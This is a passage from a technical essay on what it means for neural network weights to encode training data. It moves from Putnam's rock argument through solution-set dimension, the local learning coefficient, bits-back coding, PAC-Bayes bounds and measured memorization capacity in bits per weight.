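### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers made a similar argument about computation long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Hilary Putnam claimed in 1988 that every ordinary physical object, such as a rock, implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the construction for a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock is never in the same physical condition twice, so we can call its conditions in the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇. If "A" means s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" means s₂, s₄ or s₆, then the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, as required. John Searle argued in 1990,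 in less detail, that the wall behind him could be seen as running the word processor WordStar.

If every physical system ran every algorithm, calling something a computer would tell us nothing about it. *Computation in Context* (Curtis-Trudel, 2024) gives the example of a robot navigating an obstacle course. We would like to predict its path from the algorithm it runs, but we can't if it runs every pathfinding algorithm at once.

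The list that says which physical conditions count as "A" plays the same role as the pad, and several replies take its complexity into account. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers someone who claims that a waterfall plays chess. To use it, one would need a program to turn chess positions into states of the waterfall and to turn later states back into moves. He conjectures that a program could play equally well without the waterfall, using about as much time and memory. K(x) − K(x|w) applies the same test to networks, but it compares the lengths of the shortest programs that produce x with and without the weights, rather than time and memory. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, ranks rival interpretations of a physical system by their Kolmogorov complexity. A commenter on Manheim's post *Refuting Searle's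 wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* suggests a ratio, in effect K(x|w)/K(x), where x is a record of a brain's activity and w is a record of a sandstorm. A ratio near 0 would suggest that the sandstorm emulates the brain, but the commenter expects it to be near 1.

Chalmers's own reply places requirements on the system instead of measuring complexity. The first is that its transitions be lawful. Whenever the system is in a condition labeled A, it must go on to one labeled B, however it reached A, and the same must hold for states that never come up on a given run. Putnam's rock fails because slightly different weather would have put it through different conditions. But Chalmers found this requirement easy to meet. A rock that contains a clock and a dial meets it for every automaton that takes no input. For automata that take inputs, a dial and a record of all past inputs are enough,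 provided that the outputs are right. With those parts, a machine that always prints 0 could count as one that tests whether a number is prime and prints 0 either way.

He therefore added a second requirement for automata whose states have several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must be able to vary independently. The trick of recording everything now fails in practice, because every region would have to record the contents of all the others. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and reach about 5 × 10^47 times its original size after 100 steps.

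The lawfulness requirement also applies to encoding. If the data had been different, the same decoder should have returned the different data. Suppose we retrain the eight-bit network on new coin flips and its weights become 00100111. The pad for the old flips now gives 11111001, which matches the new flips only by luck. The requirement therefore excludes the pad without using Kolmogorov complexity, but applying it requires a range of possible datasets and a training procedure. A single trained network is more like a single run of an automaton. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replied to Chalmers by defending only a claim about single runs. He claimed that over a finite period, every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton does on one run.

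The lawfulness requirement is nearly as easy to meet for encoding as it was for the rock. Suppose training always starts from the same weights and makes no random choices. A decoder could then list the final weights for each of the 4.3 billion possible lookup tables. If no two tables lead to exactly the same weights, this decoder always identifies the right table, even if the choice of table affects only the last few digits of the weights.

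Chalmers's requirement of separate regions doesn't apply to stored data. He requires them because a computation consists of parts that affect one another. The parts of stored data don't have to affect one another, so the data can be spread over the weights in any way that a decoder can undo. In the previous section, for example, the order of thirteen neurons stored a complete lookup table, though no neuron corresponded to any one of the 32 labels.

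### Five choices

Curtis-Trudel lists seven kinds of constraint that philosophers have proposed to block Putnam's conclusion, and judges that none has clearly won. He suggests accepting that an object computes only relative to a way of labeling its states. He compares this with Gottlob Frege's example of a pile of playing cards, which is 52 if we count cards and 1 if we count packs. Once we choose what to count, the number depends only on the pile. I think the same is true of encoding, and that a definition must specify five things before it gives a determinate answer.

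1. The data can be one particular item or a draw from a distribution. If a coin toss decides which of two patternless million-bit files goes into a network's weights, the weights hold at most 1 bit by Shannon's measure and nearly a million by Kolmogorov's. According to *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), Shannon's mutual information is roughly the average of Kolmogorov's, but as with entropy, the match is only sure to be close if the distribution is simple to describe. A description of this one would have to include both files.

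2. The definition has to say which decoders count and what they cost. It can allow every program and charge for length, set a time limit, or allow only a narrow class, such as the linear maps that many researchers use to read activations. It also has to say whether the reader gets any keys for free. Aaronson draws a useful lesson from complexity theory: a claim that two problems are equivalent is empty if the procedure that translates between them could solve them unaided. Similarly, a decoder tells us most about a network when it is too weak to produce the data without it.

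3. The reference model determines what counts as already known. Morris and colleagues replace K(x) − K(x|w) with K(x|r) − K(x|r, w), where r is the reference model, so that a network gets no credit for what r could have supplied. If r already includes the rule "return the first bit", a network trained on the first-bit task adds nothing. For ordinary text, they used a larger model trained on a superset of the same data, and estimated both terms from the probabilities that the models gave the text. Any passage that the larger model had itself memorized would then look like general knowledge.

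4. There has to be some tolerance for noise, both in the data and in the weights. If a network gets 31 of the 32 labels right, a decoder can correct it with 5 more bits that say which label to flip, so it is reasonable to credit the network with about 27 bits. Noise in the weights matters because of decoders like the list of 4.3 billion outcomes. If a decoder may read every weight to its last digit, then almost any difference in the training data could count as encoded. If we round the weights first, only differences that survive the rounding count.

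5. The definition has to say whether the network must use the data. K(x) − K(x|w) counts the file in the extra neurons in full, while a definition that looks only at the network's behaviour counts none of it.

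## Encoding as weights that cannot vary freely

The argument behind Wentworth's exercise suggests a definition of encoding that needs no separate decoder. Under this definition, a network stores data only to the extent that its weights can't vary while still reproducing the training data. For a network with N weights, the amount stored is N minus the dimension of the solution set, which is the set of all weight settings that reproduce the data. The small network from the first section, with three weights and the single example (3, 1) → 4, has a two-dimensional solution set, so it stores 3 − 2 = 1. A file in a disconnected neuron adds nothing to this amount, because the weights that hold it can vary freely.

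### Behavioural gradients

The dimension of a solution set is usually hard to find directly, but Hebbar bounds it using quantities computed at a single setting of the weights. For each training input, he uses the direction in weight space that changes the network's output on that input fastest. He calls this the behavioural gradient, to distinguish it from the gradient of the loss. In the small network, the output is w₃(w₁a + w₂b) when the hidden neuron is on, so the behavioural gradient for the input (a, b) is (w₃a, w₃b, h). The table gives it for four training examples at the weights (1, −1, 2).

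| Example | Behavioural gradient | New constraint? |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) → 4 | (6, 2, 2) | Yes |
| (6, 2) → 8 | (12, 4, 4) | No, it is twice the first |
| (2, 0) → 4 | (4, 0, 2) | Yes |
| (1, 3) → 0 | (0, 0, 0) | No, the neuron is off |

The bound takes three steps:

1. Make the gradients for the k training examples the columns of a matrix G. The rank of G is the number of independent gradients, which is 2 here.
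2. Moving along the solution set changes none of the training outputs, so every direction within the set is perpendicular to every behavioural gradient.
3. Two perpendicular spaces can't have dimensions that add up to more than N, so the solution set has dimension at most N − rank G.

A network therefore stores at least rank G. The bound is exact in the example, where the four examples together require w₁w₃ = 2 and w₂w₃ = −2. These equations leave a curve of solutions, and moving along it only rescales the hidden neuron. The bound is also exact whenever all k gradients are independent. Otherwise, the solution set can be smaller than the bound allows. For instance, if a network with one weight returns w² and the correct output is 0, w = 0 is the only solution, even though the gradient there is 0.

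The same rank appears in the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along N perpendicular directions. If fᵢ is the output on example i and yᵢ the correct answer, the loss ½Σ(fᵢ − yᵢ)² has the Hessian

GGᵀ + Σ(fᵢ − yᵢ)∇²fᵢ.

At a solution with zero loss, every error fᵢ − yᵢ is zero, so only GGᵀ remains. It has the same rank as G, so counting the nonzero eigenvalues of GGᵀ gives the rank of G.

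In the comments on Hebbar's post, Spencer Becker-Kahn objected that the bound is a standard fact about smooth functions, known as the submersion theorem, and would be unlikely to yield a substantial result about deep learning on its own. Hebbar replied that the mathematics was only groundwork. Becker-Kahn also asked Hebbar to spell out the link between outputs and loss, since outputs can change while the loss stays constant. Hebbar conceded that this can happen at a local minimum, but said it cannot happen at a global minimum of a regression task, where only one set of outputs has zero loss. Both accepted that the ranks are equal at such a global minimum under squared error.

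They disagreed more about what a low rank means. Hebbar attributed it to information loss, because if a network gives two inputs identical activations at some layer, their gradients are identical for all the weights after that layer. Becker-Kahn objected that this shows only that information loss can lead to a low rank, and that "information loss" might be little more than another name for a low rank. Hebbar replied that he meant a strong suggestion, not a proof, and asked for a plausible way to get a low rank without losing information. The first two rows of the table are an example. The inputs (3, 1) and (6, 2) have parallel gradients, but the hidden neuron has different activations for them, 2 and 4. Another commenter's phrase, "redundant data", describes this case better than "information loss" does.

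He later wrote that he no longer thought the exact claim was relevant to practical networks. An approximate version seemed salvageable to him, but he doubted its value. The argument also requires more weights than training examples, so it doesn't apply to most language models.

### Ten dimensions and thirty-two

Suppose a network has learned the first-bit task and its first layer ignores bits two to five, because all the weights from those bits are 0. Every activation then depends only on the first bit. For the 16 strings that start with 0, the gradients differ only in the entries for the weights leaving bits two to five, and each of those entries is a fixed number times the bit. Every one of these gradients has the form

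c + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃ + x₄v₄ + x₅v₅,

where x₂ to x₅ are the bits and the five vectors are the same for all 16 strings. They span at most five dimensions. The strings that start with 1 add at most five more, so rank G is at most 10.

A typical network for the lookup task has 32 independent gradients if it has enough weights and its hidden layers keep the strings apart. Its solution set then has dimension N − 32, so it stores 32.

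These numbers count dimensions, not bits, although the two happen to be equal for the lookup task. If each label were a random number with ten decimal places, the table would contain over 1,000 bits and the count would still be 32. For the first-bit task, the count is higher than the 2.3 bits it takes to pick out the rule, because ignoring a bit also constrains the weights. The smallest network for the task returns v·max(0, w₁x₁ + … + w₅x₅ + b), with w₁ = 1, b = −½, v = 2 and the other weights at 0. For its answers to stay correct, v(w₁ + b) has to remain 1 and the other four weights have to remain 0, which makes five dimensions.

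The count also depends on which solution the network finds. If a network outputs the first bit but its hidden layers keep all five, rank G can reach 32, as for a lookup table. A lookup table can also have a very low rank. Take a network that returns 2 for every string labeled 1 and −1 for every string labeled 0, and pass its output x through max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)). This turns 2 into 1 and −1 into 0, and small changes to the earlier weights no longer affect the final answer. All strings with the same label now have the same behavioural gradient, so rank G is at most 2, although the network still returns 32 random labels.

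### What training finds

If solutions with more free directions take up more of weight space, training should mostly find the solutions with the most free directions. Another team in the 2022 exercise tested this on XOR, which has only four possible inputs. They trained small networks of several widths, 150 times per width from random starting weights, and counted the near-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at the end of each run. They expected most runs to reach the maximum count, but the counts formed a roughly symmetrical hump that peaked slightly below it, and fewer runs reached the maximum in wider networks.

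Hebbar found something similar in networks with about 20 weights and four training examples. The dimension of the solution set did little to predict which solution training would find, and larger networks were less likely to end at a solution where the Hessian had less than full rank. He guessed that larger networks have many more of the less flat solutions. One reader of the XOR results similarly suggested that the solution set has so many thin spikes that they fill more of the space than its thick parts do.

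The slopes around a set of solutions also affect how large a region training reaches it from. Suppose the loss on a plane is x². The solutions form a line, and training reaches that line from every point of the plane. A flat strip of solutions would have a higher dimension, but training couldn't reach it from any more of the plane. The dimension of a solution set therefore doesn't determine the size of the region that leads to it. This is a problem for Wentworth's prediction about training, but the dimension could still be used to define how much a trained network stores.

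A separate study of XOR networks found a problem with counting weights one at a time. The researchers trained networks with three hidden neurons, one more than XOR needs, and checked whether they could remove one. They could in about 70% of 20 runs. In at least one of the other runs, two hidden neurons computed the same logic function and each supplied half of the weight to the output. Removing one of them broke the network, but doubling the output weight of the other repaired it, so the network needed only one of the two. Counting directions handles this case correctly, because raising one of the two output weights while lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing, and only their sum is fixed. Wentworth had warned that single weights might be the wrong unit for this reason.

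### The local learning coefficient

Each of these counts treats a direction as either free or fixed, but some directions are in between. If the loss is w², keeping it below 10⁻⁸ requires |w| to be below 10⁻⁴. If the loss is w⁴, |w| has only to be below 10⁻², which takes half as many decimal places. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, capture such differences by measuring how fast the room around a solution shrinks. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near the solution whose loss is within ε of its minimum. As ε goes to zero,

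V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. When m is 1, each halving of the allowed error takes about λ more bits to specify where the good settings are.

For an ordinary quadratic minimum in N dimensions, V(ε) is proportional to ε^(N/2), so λ = N/2. Each free direction lowers λ by ½. In simple cases, 2λ therefore equals the number of weights minus the dimension of the solution set. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes 2λ as a local effective dimension. The table compares the three counts at the point (0, 0) for networks with two weights.

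| Loss | Weights minus dimension of solution set | Hessian rank | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| w₁² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1 | 0 | ½ |

The counts do not match in the last two rows, where the loss is not quadratic. Lau and colleagues argue that the loss of a neural network is not quadratic near its minima either, so a count of flat directions can be misleading.

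The coefficient has another advantage, which is that smooth and reversible changes of coordinates don't affect it. Curvature lacks this property. In the small network with the single example (3, 1) → 4, the squared error has a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 88. If we multiply w₁ and w₂ by ten and divide w₃ by ten, the function stays the same but the eigenvalue rises to about 801. The coefficient is ½ in both cases. (Curvature may still be informative about activations. Chen et al. (2026), in *A Simple Connection from Loss Flatness to Compressed Neural Representations*, prove that low curvature limits how far activations can spread when the input changes slightly, and extend the result to a version of curvature that rescaling leaves alone.)

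Nobody can compute V(ε) directly for a large network. To estimate λ, Lau and colleagues start from the trained weights and take noisy training steps, with a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is n/log n times the average rise in loss, where n is the number of training examples. In tests on an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero.

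Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind the coefficient, describes Bayesian learning, which gives each setting of the weights a probability based on how well it fits the data. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a central open question is whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### Compressing language models

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses compression to study how much information a model's parameters encode about its dataset. Suppose a sender describes a trained model to a receiver and then sends n data points in a code based on that model. The paper proves that, if the model can represent the true distribution, then for a suitable code the whole message is about λ log n longer than it would be under the best possible code for someone who already knew that distribution.

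A less formal argument applies to rounding. Rounding each weight to a coarse grid moves the network a little, and the loss stays low if the good region around the solution is large enough to contain a cell of the grid. The number of bits needed per weight is then roughly

(λ/N)·log₂(1/ε).

To test this, they rounded the weights of Pythia language models, saved at many points during training and with up to 6.9 billion weights, to fewer and fewer values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with higher estimates of λ needed more values to stay within that limit. The relationship was close to a straight line over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98 for the models in the main comparison, though the fits leave out some of the saved models.

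These results suggest that the estimates measure something real, since rounding is a different procedure from letting the weights wander. They are weaker evidence about the exact value of λ, because the theory describes what happens as the allowed error goes to zero, and a rise of 0.5 is large for a language model, though other thresholds gave similar results. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model, and Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates depend on the settings of the procedure and are probably not close to the true values.

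### Precision, volume and spare copies

A commenter on Wentworth's talk pointed out that a network could use fewer weights by storing information in every digit of each one. With 16-bit weights, the most compact solution would put 16 bits of information into one weight instead of spreading them over three or four. The answers would then depend on that weight's last digit, and training would be unlikely to find such a fragile setting. A count of dimensions is the same whether a weight has to be right to one binary digit or to 16.

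Their volumes differ, but only in the constant c, which the learning coefficient leaves out. This constant matters at any realistic tolerance. Suppose two weights can each range from −1 to 1, and compare the losses 10¹²w₁² and w₁² + w₂². The first has the lower coefficient, ½ against 1, because w₂ is free. But it constrains w₁ so tightly that its good region is the smaller of the two until ε falls below about 10⁻¹². Researchers disagree about how often constants matter in practice. Some hold that the exponent dominates unless the constants are enormous. Others argue that curvatures in real networks range over many orders of magnitude, so a region with fewer free directions may well be the larger one.

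The lookup network with the clipped output shows what c can contain. Its coefficient is at most 1, since rank G is at most 2. Suppose we draw all the weights at random. The 2³² possible tables occupy separate regions of weight space, so the probability of getting a network that returns a particular table is, on average, at most 1 in 2³². Measured as −log₂ of this probability, a table takes at least 32 bits on average, so volume accounts for the 32 bits that the count of dimensions missed.

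Ordinary volume can be infinite because a free direction can go on forever. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, avoid this by using the distribution from which the network's starting weights were drawn. They estimate the probability that a random draw from this distribution would land in a region around the trained network where its outputs stay nearly the same, and treat the negative logarithm of that probability as the network's information content. To find the region's size, they measure how far it extends from the trained weights in random directions, favouring the flatter ones.

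For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the probability came to about 1 in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 for each weight, which is more than a standard 32-bit number can hold. The bit count is this high partly because the method tends to underestimate the volume, and Scherlis and Belrose don't know by how much. Training can also move weights to values that were very unlikely at the start, which adds bits whether or not the exact values matter. The bit count is therefore a poor estimate of how much text the model has stored.

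Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. The volume shrank as training went on, as one would expect if the network was taking in information. Scherlis and Belrose also "poisoned" an image classifier by training it to do well on its training images and badly on another set. By the end it had a smaller volume than a normal classifier, even when they measured the volume without using the poison images. They take this as support for the idea that training favours larger regions, but think the strong version, that training amounts to a Bayesian random draw, is probably false for real networks. (The other team in the 2022 exercise also moved from dimensions towards probability, proposing to measure the divergence between the distributions of weights before and after training.)

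Spare copies are a problem for the learning coefficient as well as for counts of dimensions. Suppose a network holds three copies of a lookup table and takes a majority vote. An error in one copy no longer affects the answer, so the weights that hold each copy can vary more freely than if it were the only one. *Simple versus Short* works out a case for a Turing machine, an idealized computer, that occasionally misreads its program. Normally, a symbol that the machine uses adds at most ½ to the coefficient, but if the machine can recover from one error in reading it, the symbol adds at most ⅓. By this measure, protecting data from damage makes a network appear to store less of it. That fits the idea that training tends toward broad regions, but it means a broader region need not correspond to a more compact network, since the network with three copies is in a broader region and uses more weights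 than it needs.

### Finding memorized data by its curvature

The measures so far give a total for the whole network, but some recent work uses curvature to find which directions in weight space hold memorized data. Earlier studies had found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, because small changes to the weights make the network forget it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) shows that memorized data nevertheless tends to occupy directions that look nearly flat when curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 examples, and another has a curvature of 100 for a single memorized example and 0 for the rest. Their average curvatures are 1 and 0.1. Treating directions with near-zero eigenvalues as free to vary may therefore discard memorized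 data.

They tested this by removing the flatter directions from three layers of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights and public training data. To make the calculation feasible, they approximated each layer's curvature from the activations going in and the gradients coming out. The model completed 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages word for word before the edit and 3.4% after it. On a separate set of famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. Another method, which needs examples of what to remove, did about as well on the training passages, but the model could still complete 60% of the quotations. Removing the flatter directions also raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, from 19.0 to 22.8.

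The edit also weakened other abilities, which shows how hard it is to separate memorized data from everything else. The model kept 95% to 106% of its score on tests of logical reasoning, but only 74% to 86% on factual questions it had to answer without a source and 66% to 74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized sums, or arithmetic may depend on precise mechanisms that few inputs use. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which. They also don't claim to have erased the memorized passages, which further training might bring back.

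Images with random labels make a cleaner test, because a network can get those labels right only by memorizing them. Merullo and colleagues trained an image classifier with 10% random labels. Before the edit, it gave the memorized label for 81.6% of the affected images and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorized label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images also rose, from 67.0% to 71.7%.

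Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found that this separation depends on the layer. For each layer of a small image classifier, they computed the exact Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The training set included 500 images of pure noise with random labels, all of which the network had learned. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, accuracy on real images was close to its maximum, but the network got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. In the last layer, accuracy on real images and on noise rose together as they kept more directions, so no cutoff separated the two.

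The data used to compute the matrix also mattered. In a second network, trained with 10% wrong labels, a layer near the end separated memorized labels from correct ones when the researchers computed the matrix on correctly labeled images, but less clearly when they included the wrong labels. In a small transformer that had memorized a set of regression problems, removing low-ranked directions from an attention layer only made the model worse. Doing the same in a multilayer perceptron layer made the model worse on the memorized problems but better on new ones, closing about half the gap to its best performance earlier in training.

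Bernstein and colleagues also tried to locate single examples in the weights by computing the matrix for one image and removing its top directions. Accuracy on the real training images was still 99.8% after they removed nine directions for a real image, but accuracy on all the noise images fell from 100% to 75.6% after they removed nine for a noise image. The network had memorized each noise image's label separately, but the directions that held one label also held parts of others.

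## Encoding as bits of information about the data

Counting dimensions or volumes shows how tightly training has fixed the weights. It doesn't show how much the weights reveal about the data, which is what mutual information measures. Let D be a random training set and W the weights that training produces from it. Their mutual information is

I(D;W) = H(D) − H(D|W) = H(W) − H(W|D).

If training always starts from the same weights and makes no random choices, the dataset determines the final weights. H(W|D) is then zero, so the mutual information equals H(W), the entropy of the weights. As with the decoder that listed the final weights for every lookup table, a difference in the last digits of the weights is enough to tell two datasets apart. For the lookup task, the mutual information may therefore reach 32 bits after one step of training, when the network still gets many labels wrong. Starting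 from random weights can help, because nobody could then tell from a tiny difference in the final weights which table the network was trained on.

The mutual information is also undefined unless we specify which other datasets could have occurred, which is why Morris and colleagues abandoned it as a practical measure. For instance, if no other table was possible, the mutual information is zero even for a network that returns every label correctly.

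### The cost of a noisy weight

One way around both problems is to describe a trained network by a distribution over weight settings instead of a single setting. Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), presented this as a problem about sending messages. A sender knows the training inputs and the correct outputs, a receiver knows only the inputs, and both have agreed on an architecture. The sender trains a network, then sends its weights and any corrections its outputs need. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Sending every weight to the same high precision would waste bits, because some weights can vary a lot without making the outputs much worse.

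The sender therefore chooses a distribution Q for each weight, narrow if the exact value matters and wide if it doesn't. Before training, the two of them also agreed on a distribution P, the prior. They then use a trick known as "bits back":

1. The sender uses a supply of random bits to pick a precise weight from Q.
2. The sender transmits this weight in a code based on P, followed by the corrections.
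3. The receiver, who now has all the correct outputs, runs the same training procedure and obtains Q.
4. From Q and the precise weight, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used.

The random bits could have been a useful message of their own, so it is fair to subtract them from the cost. Suppose P is spread evenly over 1,024 values and Q over 64 of them. The precise weight costs 10 bits to send, but the receiver gets 6 back, so the net cost is 4. In general, the expected net cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior to Q,

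KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/P(w)).

A weight adds nothing to the divergence if it can vary as freely under Q as under P. The file written into disconnected neurons therefore adds no bits, as long as Q lets those weights vary that freely. If Q is P restricted to a region of good weights, the divergence is −log₂ of the probability that a random draw from P lands in that region. Scherlis and Belrose estimated this quantity.

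The divergence also charges for distance. If P is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Q is just as wide but centred on 3, the weight costs 4.5 nats, or about 6.5 bits. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

KL(Q‖P) is defined for a single dataset because we choose P and Q. If the dataset D is random and W is drawn from Q, the average of KL(Q‖P) over datasets is at least the mutual information I(D;W), as Achille and Soatto (2017) explain in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. The two are equal when P is the average of Q over all datasets. Finding that average would mean training on every possible dataset, so in practice people choose a convenient P and accept an overestimate of the mutual information.

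Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, turned this into a definition with an adjustable tolerance. For a fixed P and a number β, they choose the Q that minimizes

E[L(w)] + β·KL(Q‖P),

where L is the training loss and the average is over weights drawn from Q. The KL divergence of this Q is the information in the weights at level β. A small β puts accuracy first and makes Q narrow. A large β makes information expensive, so Q spreads out and the loss rises. They warn against reading P and Q as beliefs, or as the distribution of results from repeated training. They are only a choice of code.

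If P and Q are normal distributions, the best Q is wide in flat directions and narrow in curved ones. With a broad prior, a direction with four times the curvature allows half the spread and takes one more bit. This relates curvature to information, but the resulting number can be far too high. Achille and colleagues tested a one-parameter model for which they could also estimate the mutual information, and the curvature-based measure was orders of magnitude higher. In ordinary networks, describing millions of weights takes far more bits than sending the labels directly. Achille and colleagues therefore care less about the value at any one β than about how it changes with β.

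### What the divergence says about new data

The same divergence appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how badly a network can do on data it hasn't seen. Suppose the N training examples are independent draws from one source, the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and P was fixed before anyone saw the data. Then for any fixed β above ½, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test loss ≤ [training loss + (β/N)(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))] / (1 − 1/(2β)),

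with the divergence in nats and both losses averaged over Q. Take 10,000 examples, a training loss of 0, β = 1 and δ = 0.01. If the weights contain 500 nats, the test loss is at most about 0.10. If they contain 5,000, the bound is about 1.0, which everyone knew already. Memorizing 10,000 random yes-or-no labels takes about 6,900 nats, so the bound gives no false reassurance about a network that has only memorized its data.

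Achille and Soatto checked this relationship between labels and nats on small photographs in ten classes. They replaced a growing share of the labels on 30,000 images with random ones and measured an upper bound on the information the network needed to fit them. When all the labels were random, the bound was about 3 nats per image higher. A random choice among ten classes contains ln 10, or 2.30 nats, so the estimate was roughly right but somewhat high.

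They also predicted when a network would stop memorizing. If training minimizes the loss plus β times the information, learning one random label lowers the loss by 2.30 nats and adds 2.30β to the penalty. Memorizing therefore lowers the total only if β is below 1. As β rose past a value around 1, networks of several designs switched sharply from fitting random labels to failing to fit them. With real labels, a network could still fit the data over a wide range of β above 1, because the same information helps with many images.

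The 2022 exercise that counted flat directions on XOR also proposed using the KL divergence between two distributions, Q and P. Q is the distribution of weights that training reaches from random starting points, and P is nearly uniform over weights not too far from the start. In the example from the first section, 100 weights with ten values each have 10^100 possible settings. If training ends at random among 10^70 of them, the divergence is log₂ 10^30, or about 100 bits, which is 30 fixed weights at 3.3 bits each. The divergence therefore matches a count of fixed weights in simple cases, and it still works when the solutions form several pieces of different dimensions. The exercise concedes that this makes its argument about compression rather empty, since a broad basin gets a short description only because P defines how long descriptions are. The substantive question is then which P real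 networks behave as if they used.

### Separating memorization from generalization

KL(Q‖P) covers everything that training has fixed, so it is positive for a network that has learned the first-bit rule, even though the network may have kept nothing about particular examples. Achille and Soatto isolated the part about particular examples as the information in the weights about the labels that even someone who knew the true distribution of the data couldn't have predicted. Learning the distribution takes a limited number of bits however large the dataset is, while memorizing labels takes more bits for every example. They judged that computing this part is at least as hard as training the network, and used an upper bound instead.

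Morris and colleagues make the same separation for a single model and a single passage. They wanted a definition that depends only on the finished model and the passage, not the training procedure. They split the total for a passage x and a trained model w, K(x) − K(x|w), into *unintended memorization* and *generalization*, or intended memorization. Unintended memorization is the part measured against a reference model r, K(x|r) − K(x|r, w), and generalization is the rest.

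Their estimates rely on arithmetic coding, a method that can turn any language model into a code that uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a passage of probability p. For K(x|r), they use the reference model's probability. For K(x|r, w), they use whichever model gives the higher one. The estimate of unintended memorization is therefore

max(0, log₂(p_w(x)/p_r(x))).

Suppose the reference model gives a passage probability 2^−100 and the trained model gives it 2^−20. Encoding the passage takes 100 bits with the reference model alone and 20 with the trained model, so 80 bits count as unintended memorization. If encoding it without any model would take 400 bits, the trained model saves 380 bits in total, and the other 300 count as generalization. If the trained model had instead given the passage probability 2^−120, unintended memorization would be zero, because the reference model alone encodes the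 passage in fewer bits.

The same formula gives the two counts from the first section for the toy tasks. Any network that assigns probability 1 to every correct label has memorized 32 bits relative to a reference that treats each label as a coin flip. If the reference instead gives the five copying rules equal probability, the first-bit network has memorized 2.3 bits.

The estimate can be much lower than the true amount because it uses only the models' predictions, so it misses information such as the file in the disconnected neurons. Adding up the amounts for individual passages can also miss information. If a network stores only whether two coin flips were the same, it has 1 bit of information about the pair but none about either flip alone. For the Shannon version, Morris and colleagues prove that when the examples are independent given the true model, the sum over examples is at most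 the amount for the whole dataset, which is at most the entropy of the weights.

The reference model is the weakest part of the method for natural text, since nobody knows the true distribution. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using strings from an artificial language with a known grammar. A typical string takes 6 log₂ 60, or about 35.4 bits, before a model has learned anything about the language, and about 20.9 bits given that it is one of 2 million grammatical strings. Knowing the grammar can therefore save about 14.5 bits per string. The study also compares training strings with grammatical strings that the model was not trained on, so an advantage for the training strings points to memorization.

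### How many bits fit in a weight

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can memorize by training it on random data, which has no patterns to generalize from. They used small GPT-2-style language models, with about 100,000 to 20 million weights, and strings of 64 tokens. Each token was chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 11 bits and a string contained 704. The models memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorized bits levelled off. They call this maximum the model's capacity, and it was roughly proportional to the number of weights.

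Models trained with 16-bit numbers memorized an average of 3.51 bits per weight, and models trained with 32-bit numbers memorized 3.83, so doubling the file size increased what the models could memorize by only about 9%. Individual models ranged from about 2.9 to 4.2 bits per weight. These figures are lower bounds, because the models might have memorized more if they had been trained differently.

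Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, had found a capacity of about 2 bits per weight with a different kind of data. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a name, birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained models on biographies that stated these facts in varied wording. The employer determined the place of work, so the other five facts about each name contain about 47 bits. They used how well a model predicted the facts to calculate the fewest bits it could be storing.

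Two studies repeated the measurement of Morris and colleagues in other settings. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a complete model with 2.2 million weights on random strings, and also trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random strings.

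| Study | What the models stored | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, whole model | Random strings | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit numbers | Random strings | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit numbers | Random strings | 3.51 |
| Tan and colleagues, LoRA adapters | Random strings | 2.0 to 3.4 |
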